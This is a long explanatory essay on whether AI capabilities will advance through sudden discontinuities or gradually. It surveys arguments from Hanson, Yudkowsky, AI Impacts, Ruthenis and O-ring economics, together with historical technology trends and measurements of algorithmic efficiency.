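Heyes's work gives one reason to expect slow learning. She points out that one person cannot send a mental mechanism directly to another. Children learn to read through a long period of demonstration, correction and encouragement. If many human skills depend on practice with feedback, written records may contain only part of what a machine needs, and it would have to learn the rest by trial and error. Some knowledge is not recorded at all. For example, sometimes only the people who prepare a food know how to make it safe.

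On the other hand, developers can train a machine on many texts at once and copy it when it has finished learning, whereas a child can read only one book at a time and every new child has to start again. Heyes contrasts the way people really learn with an imaginary "reading chip" that would put literacy straight into a child's brain, and copying a trained program is much like installing that chip. The slow learning would then need to happen only once, though copying would not make it any faster the first time. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a large and varied community of AIs might also advance faster through something like cultural evolution, but he noted that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily.

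To learn how long each doubling would take, researchers have to measure how quickly machines turn recorded knowledge into usable skills. Evidence about humans cannot settle this, because a child's progress depends on human memory and reading speed, and on the patience of teachers.

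## When a unified architecture would produce a jump

If somebody found one simple mechanism that let a machine learn quickly from written records, the size of any jump in AI would depend on what everyone could already do at the time. People who expect a jump often suppose that such a mechanism exists and will eventually be found, and they could be right about that even if its discovery didn't produce the jump they expect.

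### The one-algorithm argument

AI Impacts describes this argument for a jump. If a technology is simple, people may find it in a few steps, or even one. If it is also valuable, each step should bring a huge amount of progress. Intelligence, or something close to it, may be both simple and valuable.

AI Impacts gives three reasons why people suspect that intelligence is simple. Evolution produced it fairly quickly. The mental moves needed to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires, as long as a system can also navigate many different subjects. And deep learning may already be the simple algorithm behind intelligence, and need only more hardware and some adjustment. This last reason counts against a jump, because researchers can't suddenly discover an algorithm they already have.

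Even if a simple core exists, it will cause a large jump only under four further conditions:

1. Nobody has found the core yet.
2. Weaker versions of it, and rival methods, are of little use.
3. The computing power and data it needs are already available.
4. It raises a measure that people were already trying to raise.

### What if researchers already have the core?

If the first condition fails, people can do the remaining work gradually by building bigger machines, gathering data and correcting faults. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster then at Open Philanthropy, made this point in a 2021 discussion in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. As she understood Yudkowsky, he had come to place the great innovation in brain design somewhere between dinosaurs and the first primates or birds, rather than between chimpanzees and humans, and thought it had allowed later brains to improve by growing.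 Cotra asked why the matching innovation in AI should lie in the future, since it could have been the neural networks of the 1960s or the training method that made them practical in the 1980s.

A little more hardware could still cause a jump if it made a known algorithm much better. But AI Impacts points out that developers would then have a strong reason to buy a lot of hardware early, so they would probably have already bought the cheap improvements by the time they approached human-level AI.

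### Weaker versions and rival methods

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a jump when early versions can't do the job at all. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to fly far enough, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no aircraft could make the crossing until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The speed record for carrying a military load across the Atlantic jumped by 351 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

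A general core might produce a sudden jump if it were worthless below a certain level of quality. Most software, however, is useful before it is excellent, and it usually replaces programs that were already useful. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can be copied onto millions of computers at once but replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Easy copying can therefore magnify a jump that has some other cause, but it can't create one.

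Competition with people might also create a threshold, because an AI slightly worse than a human worker could be worth little and one slightly better could be worth a great deal. AI Impacts doubts this, since people vary in skill and no machine is equally good at every task, so an AI would overtake different workers at different times.

### Computing power, data and knowledge

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It is a definition of general intelligence that fits on one line, but no computer can run it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, according to a formal measure that rewards success across a wide range of environments.

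AIXI starts with every computer program that could be generating what it observes. It drops the programs that conflict with its observations so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. A remaining program that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much weight. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs, assuming it will also choose well later.

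No agent does better than AIXI in every possible environment, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains, though a specialist may beat it in a particular one. But AIXI can't be computed, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this the model's major drawback. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes a nearly optimal version that a computer could approach by making better and better guesses. The guesses eventually settle on a good action, but the computer can't tell when they have.

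Even a finite version would be impractical if it tried every program. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of 100 bits, which is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Practical approximations have learned, without being told the rules, to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker. These are small games, and the theory had been complete for years, though Hutter considered the result a breakthrough. He also expected human intelligence to be messy to model, even though ideal rational behaviour has a neat definition.

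Backpropagation is a simple method that eventually worked, and a programmer can write it in a few lines. It trains a neural network by tracing each error backwards to find how much every connection contributed to it, then adjusting the connections slightly. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, but for the next two decades computers were too slow, and labelled data too scarce, to train large networks with it. It became famous in 2012, when a network called AlexNet, trained with it on fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled images, won an image recognition contest.

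If nobody had thought of backpropagation until 2012, the chips and images needed to train neural networks would already have existed. Neural networks might have gone from untried to best in the world within months. But image recognition as a whole would not have jumped very far, because rival methods were already improving. Grace puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet contest, although that trend covered just two years.

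A core can also lack knowledge. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, which used one procedure for every problem. It compared the current situation with the goal, looked for an action that would reduce the difference, and set a new goal if something prevented that action. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent has to take a child to nursery school. A car would cover the distance, but its battery is flat, so the new goal is to get a working battery. By 1969 the program had tackled eleven kinds of problem, including logic proofs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But for each kind, a person first had to describe the objects, the possible moves and the differences each move would reduce.

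Newell later worked with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom on Soar, which treats every task as a search for the next step. When Soar gets stuck, it sets a smaller goal, and when it reaches that goal, it stores the solution as a new rule. Newell proposed Soar as a unified theory of human thought. In the 1990s a version of Soar flew simulated aircraft in American military exercises, but it needed more than 5,000 handwritten rules.

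Both programs had a unified architecture, but their abilities grew only as fast as people could supply knowledge about each new subject. A believer in a simple core can reasonably reply that these were the wrong cores, and that the right one would learn for itself. But such a learner would still depend on the data available when somebody invents it.

### A measure that people want to raise

Some measures jump easily because nobody cares about them. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which could rise sharply if one rich person took an interest. The steamship *Great Eastern* is a historical example. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of the trend, extended in the usual way. But its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years.

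The evolution of human intelligence may have a similar explanation. Humans do far more science than chimpanzees, but natural selection did not select for scientific ability. AI Impacts argues that it favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and it is much less clear that humans were a sudden improvement by that standard. If so, the chimpanzee argument gives little reason to expect a jump in abilities that thousands of engineers are deliberately trying to improve.

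AI Impacts also has a theoretical reason to expect measures of value to rise smoothly. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the new gun would also cost much more, so buyers wouldn't suddenly get much more value for money. Likewise, if investors expect a general core to be worth trillions of dollars, they will spend heavily to find it and to sell partial versions along the way.

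This reasoning assumes that people can foresee the payoff. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Grace notes that people seem not to have realized such weapons were possible until it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge scale.

A jump in a measure few people have worked to improve can also be important later. Yudkowsky's example was the Wright brothers' first flight, which he thought nobody could have predicted from trends in travel. Cotra replied that people had put little effort into flying, and that the first flight did not immediately change measures such as the cost of travelling a mile. Both points are correct, because the same invention can be a jump for engineers and a gradual change for passengers. A forecaster therefore has to name the measure in advance.

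### The size of the insight

We can estimate how big an insight would have to be to cause a large jump today by comparing its efficiency gain with the usual rate of progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers need a sixth of the computing power for the same performance. At that rate, an insight that makes algorithms G times as efficient is worth log G / log 6 years of progress. The table shows what this implies.

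| Gain in efficiency from one insight | Years of progress at sixfold a year |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 |
| 1 million times | 7.7 |
| 60 million times | 10 |

Hanson imagined twenty deep insights that together would raise efficiency about a millionfold. Even if they all arrived on the same day, they would fall short of a ten-year discontinuity. But this result depends heavily on the assumed rate of earlier progress. If efficiency had been rising only threefold a year, a gain of about 59,000 times would be enough.

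Measuring a jump in years can also make it look less important than it is. A company that became ten times as efficient overnight could run ten times as many copies of its AI, and a lead of 1.3 years would be valuable in a fast-moving industry.

The calculation has a more basic limit, because it assumes the old method could match the new one with enough computing power. Some people who expect a jump think today's methods will eventually stop improving, no matter how much computing power developers add. If they are right, no finite gain in efficiency would describe the difference between the two methods.

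### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. For each trend, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress and compared every new record with it. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

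They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Only 14 were both robust and worth at least a century, and ten events produced them. Besides the *Great Eastern* and the transatlantic flight, the events were Egypt's first great pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, a long-range German gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

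Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one robust jump of a century or more. That is a rough upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. Still, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had believed.

The survey also gives two base rates. In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump, but these jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all progress because each was so large. The first figure is more useful for estimating whether AI will jump next year, while the second is more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level by a jump.

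The number of discontinuities varied greatly with the type of measure. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, averaged only 0.3, and none of those discontinuities amounted to a century of progress at the previous rate. There were only six such trends, so the exact figure means little. The two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity of more than ten years.

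We can't infer from this how often simple ideas cause jumps. Grace leaves open whether insights cause more discontinuities than steady work with known methods. The *Great Eastern* seems to have owed more to its designer's ambition than to any new principle. Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a jump from an insight, since they drew on a new understanding of physics. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised that to about 4,500 times as powerful.

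A jump can also be a sign of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace made this comparison quickly and thought it needed checking. If it holds up, even a modest jump in AI might matter more for the faster progress that follows than for its size.

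### One miracle or two?

In late 2021 several people who study AI argued online about how much this history should count. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that it should count for much. He argued that an algorithm that can reason like a scientist without vast computing power is either within reach or not, and he did not see how the sizes of ships and bridges could settle that. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied that the history shows what useful ideas are like. He said that people have explored an enormous number of technologies, including many in computer science, and that most progress has come from so many contributions that their effects average out.

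Shulman did expect progress to become extremely fast once AI systems helped to improve AI, but without any great leap in algorithms. It would be a "separate, additional miracle" if somebody also found, at exactly the same time, an algorithm far better than everything before it, with no weaker predecessors.

Bensinger answered that there was only one miracle. He thinks of general intelligence as a discrete invention, the ability to reason in long chains about messy physical situations. A machine with that ability could do physics, pharmacology and AI research, so its invention would also start the rapid improvement that Shulman expected. Bensinger said that every invention goes from absent to present, and that general intelligence would have a much bigger effect than an invention like Microsoft Word did.

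The comparison with Word helps Shulman more than Bensinger. When Word appeared in 1983, people already had WordStar and other word processors, so the first version changed little. Bensinger's argument requires general intelligence to have no such useful predecessors. Another participant suggested that the language model GPT-3 and Tesla's driver-assistance system already reasoned about the physical world, though badly. Bensinger did not think they really did. Their disagreement is therefore about whether this kind of reasoning exists in weak forms, which we can't learn from the history of ships.

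In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman says that measurable progress in software has not been jumpy enough to bring ten years' gains in one year. He would think Yudkowsky was right if graphs of performance in programming or the Putnam mathematics competition bent sharply because of one discovery rather than more computing power. The discovery would need to have a much bigger effect than the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

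### A threshold of generality

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argued in more detail that a machine either has general intelligence or lacks it. A computer is called universal if it can carry out every possible computation, and one that falls slightly short can't do so however long it runs. Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in a similar way, because people can invent new concepts and reason with them, using pen and paper when their memory runs out. He argues that any agent in a world too big to hold in its mind needs this ability, since it can't know in advance which concepts it will need.

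Ruthenis allows that a machine's general ability might be weak when it first crossed the threshold, and have little influence on what the machine did. Similarly, humans with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years. But he expects an AI to go through this stage very quickly, because developers will already have given it vast computing power and many skills.

One critic replied that the threshold for universal computation is extremely low. A system called Rule 110 consists of a row of black and white cells. A table with eight entries determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Given a long enough row and the right starting pattern, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a laptop can, though too slowly to be useful. If thinking is similar, the simple neural networks of the 1990s may already have crossed the threshold,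 and everything since then has been improvement in speed and skill.

Ruthenis answered that if universality alone were enough, programmers would have built a general AI by hand in the last century. He thinks the ability appears only when a system has accumulated a critical mass of concepts and specialized skills. This makes his position more plausible but also closer to Hanson's, because the threshold now depends on a large amount of content.

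Others accepted that there may be a threshold but expected large gains before it. One of them illustrated this with a geometric series. Suppose each useful idea an AI has leads, on average, to r more. One idea then leads to a total of 1/(1 − r), counting itself. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99, and it has no limit when r reaches 1. Anyone tracking the total would therefore see it climb steeply before r reached the threshold at 1.

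*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* makes a shorter case for a threshold. It argues that the ability to generalize comes in jumps, so a small improvement may suddenly take a machine past the threshold. Its evidence includes grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. The change looks abrupt on published graphs, but a reply to the essay points out that these graphs use a logarithmic scale, which compresses the later part of training, and that in one of them the change begins only about 3 per cent of the way through. On a logarithmic axis from one step to a million, that point is three quarters of the way along, so a slow improvement over the remaining 97 per cent looks sudden.

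Language models have made scientific breakthroughs since Ruthenis wrote, when he could point out that they had made none. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results, including a proof, formalized in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be. Ruthenis had already allowed that an AI below the threshold might make small discoveries by combining known ideas, and he could say the same of this proof. He proposed a clear test, which was for an AI to invent a new field of science, but he thought that any machine able to pass it would already be too powerful to control. His theory therefore gives forecasters very little to look for before the jump.

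## How a system of many parts can also jump

Ruthenis's threshold depends on a large amount of accumulated skill, so even a mind made of many parts might improve suddenly. Hanson expects the opposite, because he thinks improving one module among many does little for the whole. Whether he is right depends on how the parts combine.

### Average, product and weakest part

Suppose a system has ten parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1. Nine score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, then somebody raises the weak one to 0.9. We can calculate the system's performance in at least three ways. The average suits an exam with ten separate papers, where one bad paper loses at most a tenth of the marks. The product suits a job with ten steps in which one mistake ruins everything. If each score is the chance of getting a step right, and mistakes are independent, the product is the chance that the job succeeds.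 The minimum suits a convoy, which travels only as fast as its slowest lorry.

| Formula | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.82 | 0.90 | up by a tenth |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.35 | nine times as high |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.9 | nine times as high |

Hanson's claim is correct if performance is the average of the parts' scores. Raising one part from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the average by 0.08 if there are ten parts and by only 0.008 if there are a hundred. If performance is the product of the scores, the same improvement multiplies it by nine, however many parts there are. The minimum also rises ninefold, provided no other part scores below 0.9. Improving one of the nine good parts instead doesn't change the minimum, so under that measure most improvements help even less than Hanson expects, while a few help far more.

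His argument still has some force when the parts' success rates multiply. Suppose a job has a hundred steps, and ninety-nine of them each succeed 90% of the time. Improving the weak step from 10% to 90% raises the chance of finishing the job from about 3 in a million to 27 in a million, a ninefold gain that still leaves the system useless. A system with many parts can jump to a useful level only if nearly all of them already work very well.

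A ninefold gain would be a discontinuity of about twelve years if performance had been growing by 20 per cent a year. But this assumes that the weak part was fixed all at once. If it improved gradually over twelve years, performance would also improve gradually. A jump in the whole system still has to come from a jump in one of its parts, and the formulas determine how much of that jump reaches the whole.

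*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes a family of formulas for combining scores, with the average at one end and the minimum at the other. The geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, lies between them. Fourati applied these formulas to published scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which averaged 58 per cent across ten mental abilities but scored zero for storing long-term memories. Raising that zero to 30 would add only 3 points to the average, but it would lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55 per cent. The 16 is somewhat artificial, because Fourati replaces zero with one in a million to keep the result from being zero. A formula for combining test scores also can't show whether poor memory holds back the other abilities. Researchers would have to repair the memory and see what else improves.

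### Kremer's O-rings

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applied the product formula to firms. It is named after the O-rings that sealed joints in the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle had thousands of components, but it exploded because cold weather made the O-rings malfunction. In Kremer's model, quantity can't make up for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

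The model also implies that a better worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are already good. In a ten-step job, raising one step's score by 0.1 adds about 0.04 to the chance of success if the other nine steps score 0.9, but only 0.0002 if they score 0.5. An improvement to one step therefore helps much more if it comes late, after the other steps have improved.

This can make steady progress look sudden. If all ten steps improve together, the chance of success is 0.001 when each scores 0.5, 0.03 when each scores 0.7 and 0.35 when each scores 0.9. Almost two thirds of the final performance comes as the steps improve from 0.9 to 1. Someone who watched only finished jobs would see almost nothing for a long time and then a steep climb, though no single advance caused it. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* similarly argues that steady technical progress may barely show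 up in national income until AI is close to transforming the economy.

### Systems that do little until they are complete

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel leads OpenCog, a project to build a general AI from several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. He expects these parts to show what he calls cognitive synergy, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) describes as mental processes helping one another past bottlenecks.

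In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) illustrate the idea with a machine that needs ten components. With all ten it matches a human, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They also propose a hypothesis called "tricky" cognitive synergy, that for any particular task a simple specialized program will beat the unfinished general machine. They argue that a component that has to work with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, as they have found with OpenCog.

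If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, ordinary tests will give little warning of a general AI, because specialized programs will lead on every test until the general one is nearly complete. But people could use the same hypothesis to excuse a project that was getting nowhere, since it too would have no impressive results. They acknowledge that they have proved nothing. They also suggest that two thirds of a human brain may not be much use, yet people with brain injuries often lose one ability and keep most of the others.

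Even a small final component could cause a jump. *Missing gear for intelligence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, distinguishes a small final piece from a big final breakthrough. In one version, an AI is useless for AI research until a slight improvement lets it automate one more part of the work, and its owners then pull ahead of everyone else. *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes Hanson on a similar scenario, in which researchers already have enough simple tools and the first team to find the last general one might gain an enormous advantage. Hanson disagreed with this view but accepted that it was hard to disprove.

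Yudkowsky remarked that removing gears that make up 2 per cent of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2 per cent, but he also pointed out that human evolution can't literally have worked by adding a missing gear. Each of our ancestors had to be a working animal, so evolution could not build a machine that would work only once its last piece was added, as engineers can. A jump from adding a missing gear is therefore more plausible for AI than for the brain, and the chimpanzee argument does little to support the idea.

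The computer engineer Wei Dai argues that a few small changes in design may be enough for a large gain in ability. He says the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann must have been built much like an ordinary professor's, and can't have had separate improvements to many modules. The claim about modules is doubtful. Even if ten abilities varied independently, about one person in a million would be in the top quarter for all ten. Being slightly better at everything is also a big advantage when abilities multiply, since ten parts at 0.95 give 0.60 and ten at 0.9 give only 0.35.

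### The first machine to replace a person

Machines have very uneven abilities compared with people, and AI Impacts considers whether this could cause a jump. To replace a person completely, a machine has to be good enough at everything the job requires. By the time its worst skill is good enough, most of its other skills may be far better than a human's. For example, a self-driving car that is safe in all conditions might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling might suddenly become safer when such cars become common.

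AI Impacts answers that, by this reasoning, a jump should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are fairly common, but large discontinuities are rare. This is a reasonable argument from history, though AI Impacts concedes that people may have overlooked such jumps because they are hard to measure.

### When people can fill in

A machine rarely has to replace a person all at once. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation. But a driver who is still steering can't gain the computer's speed. People can fill in for a part the machine lacks only if they can do that part separately and pass the work back and forth easily.

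*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have an AI do the background research, find examples and draft slides in one block, then check the result. A tutor needs the same kinds of help, but between rapid exchanges with a student, so passing each piece to an AI saves much less. An AI might have little effect on tutoring until it can do the whole job.

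Where people do fill in, they may do it better than before. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) presents a model in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and workers who hand some tasks to a machine spend the time they save on the tasks they keep.

Checking reduces the effect of a weak part too. Suppose a worker learns only at the end whether the ten-step job has succeeded, and starts again if it hasn't. If one step has a 0.1 chance of success and the rest have 0.9, the worker needs about 258 steps on average to finish. Raising the weak step to 0.9 cuts this to about 29, saving nearly nine tenths of the work. If the worker can check every step and repeat only the failures, the same improvement cuts the average from 20 steps to about 11, saving less than half.

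Even when people do the stages that machines can't, automating the last stage can bring a large gain. Suppose a job has ten stages, each of which takes a person an hour and a machine a minute. Automating five stages makes the job about twice as fast, automating nine makes it almost nine times as fast, and automating all ten makes it sixty times as fast.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of the American economy, where the scarcest task limits total output. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last human tasks. These dates are rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks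 firms had automated in the past. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring some dangers sooner. Someone who wants to damage a system needs to break only one link, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could do great harm.

Firms can also get missing parts through trade. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that Europeans were ahead in innovation during the Industrial Revolution but needed to trade with the rest of the world, so their inventions spread and they gained no decisive advantage. Similarly, a company that found the last part of a general AI but lacked some of the others would need to trade with whoever had them. AI as a whole might then jump without one company getting far ahead.

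### Working on the weakest part

When the weakest part limits the whole system, developers have a strong reason to work on it. If they can raise its score from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3, the product will improve each time, and performance will climb steadily. Fixing that part also helps only until another becomes the weakest. If the next-worst part in the example had scored 0.2, the minimum would have risen only to 0.2.

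Anyone who predicts a jump from complementarity therefore has to explain how nine parts became so good while the tenth stayed so bad. Developers may have improved the nine because they were useful on their own, as speech recognition and machine translation are. The tenth may be something nobody knows how to build, even badly. Or developers may not have realized that the tenth was the problem. That is easy to imagine in a machine like Goertzel's, where a fault in one component can make all the others look poor. Extra effort on the weakest part makes progress smooth only if developers can identify that part and improve it in small steps.

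### Payoffs and thresholds

Steady improvements in boats can suddenly let people reach the next island. AI Impacts replies, as it does for faster bullets, that the cost of reaching the threshold uses up much of the gain. Grace (2015) gives another version of this reply in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, one that is a great bargain this year was already a good bargain last year, so somebody should have done it then. But Issa Rice's wiki notes that AI Impacts may be assuming people know where the threshold is.

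Crossing a threshold can also change how people work without a jump in value. Demirer and colleagues show that the most efficient way to organize work can switch abruptly while AI improves smoothly. In a simplified version of their model, a job has three steps, each taking a worker an hour by hand. Asking an AI to do one step or all three, and checking the result, takes the worker 20 minutes per attempt. The worker repeats this until the result is right. If the AI succeeds at each step less than a third of the time, doing everything by hand is quickest, and small improvements in the AI make no difference. Above a third, using the AI one step at a time is quicker. Above about 58 per cent, handing over all three steps together and checking only the final result is quicker still.

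At each switch, the old and new methods take equally long, so the total time doesn't jump. It starts to fall, or falls faster, as the AI gets better. Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion for automation in general, where the gain comes after the switch because machines improve faster than people do. This reasoning works when firms can change methods as soon as the new one is better. If laws or habits delay them long past that point, the eventual switch will bring a sudden gain.

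### The atomic bomb as a test

Both sides can find support in the first atomic bombs. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) puts the jump in explosive power per kilogram at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. The bomb's designers had to combine many improvements to get any nuclear explosion at all, which looks like complementarity. But AI Impacts attributes the jump to the enormous gap between the energy of nuclear and chemical reactions, rather than to the chain reaction, which needs a minimum amount of material. Complementarity may explain why there were no earlier, weaker atomic bombs, but it doesn't explain why the first ones were so powerful.

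A rough comparison of costs, however, shows no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, one of the early nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 to build for each ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. AI Impacts found that in 1920 a ton of TNT cost about $10,500, and enough ammonium nitrate for the same explosion cost $5,600. The comparison is rough because the 1920 prices cover only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb.

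Grace doubts that this is because the payoff had attracted effort in advance, since even physicists had not foreseen such weapons until shortly before. She also points out that one plane could now do the work of many. Planes and their crews cost much more than the bombs, so the full cost of an attack may have fallen abruptly even though the cost of explosive energy did not. Unlike the physicists of the 1930s, AI developers already expect an enormous payoff and spend accordingly. A similar surprise would therefore probably have to come from a missing part whose importance they had not recognized.

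## How many insights AI progress has taken

Researchers can count the insights behind neural networks more directly than those behind ships or bombs, by undoing one idea at a time in a modern system and measuring how much worse it becomes. Before anyone had done this thoroughly for language models, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over what a single Go program showed.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started by studying games between human experts and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, studied no human games and used no hand-written descriptions of useful patterns. Yudkowsky reported in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it ran on four specialized chips, surpassed humans after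 three days of practice and was the strongest version so far.

Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. He said that in Hanson's picture, the need for accumulated knowledge stops a machine from improving quickly in many fields at once. DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries and got a better player, without needing components from a large market of other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without the self-improvement that most of his argument relied on. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

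Hanson replied that DeepMind had added one simple, general tool to the many that computer science already had. Sorting methods and linear regression are simple too, and they beat humans at particular tasks in many fields. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, where the many details matter more than the overall design. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was anywhere near the last tool needed. Go is also a narrow domain, whereas he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across the whole economy.

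Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero's method is narrow. It works when a program can see the whole position, choose from a limited list of moves and find out for certain who won. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that humans still took centuries to learn it. His reply shows that a machine may not need human knowledge when it can practice easily and get exact feedback. Most work doesn't offer those conditions, and the language models that later led the field were trained on enormous quantities of human writing.

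In a blog post the following year, Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. He argued that seeing one shouldn't much change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky had asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending, and Hanson proposed a test in reply.

### A test using citations

If a field advances through a few huge discoveries, researchers should cite a few papers a great deal and the rest very little. Hanson cited a review in the journal *Science*, which reported that citations are spread in much the same way in most disciplines. Biologists may cite more papers than mathematicians do, but when researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions fall on the same curve. A paper with ten times the average is therefore about as rare in one field as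 in another. If progress in machine learning depended unusually heavily on a few huge discoveries, its curve should be different. Hanson predicted that it would look like that of other fields, even for recent years.

He later added his own objection that citations might depend on an advance's rank rather than its size. Suppose the best five advances in one field are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and in another 500, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If researchers in both fields cite the best advance a hundred times, the second fifty times and so on, the two citation records will be identical. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness. He also suggested that data on the value of patents would be more directly relevant.

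The *Science* review describes a model in which the more citations a paper has, the more likely it is to attract new ones. If researchers in every field tend to cite papers that are already well cited, citation curves could look alike across fields even when the underlying advances differ greatly in size. The similarity between fields is therefore weak evidence about lumpiness, and measurements of performance are a better guide.

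### Taking language models apart

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by the computing power it saves. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at recognizing images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They also quote a 2013 survey by Grace, which found that in older fields such as chess programs and physics simulations, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware and usually came in small steps.

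By a widely cited estimate, the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the way it represents the order of words or the rule for adjusting its connections during training. After each change, they measured how much computation the model needed to reach a fixed level of error.

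Most of the components made training less than twice as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The switch to the transformer and all the later improvements together made training 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100, far below 22,000.

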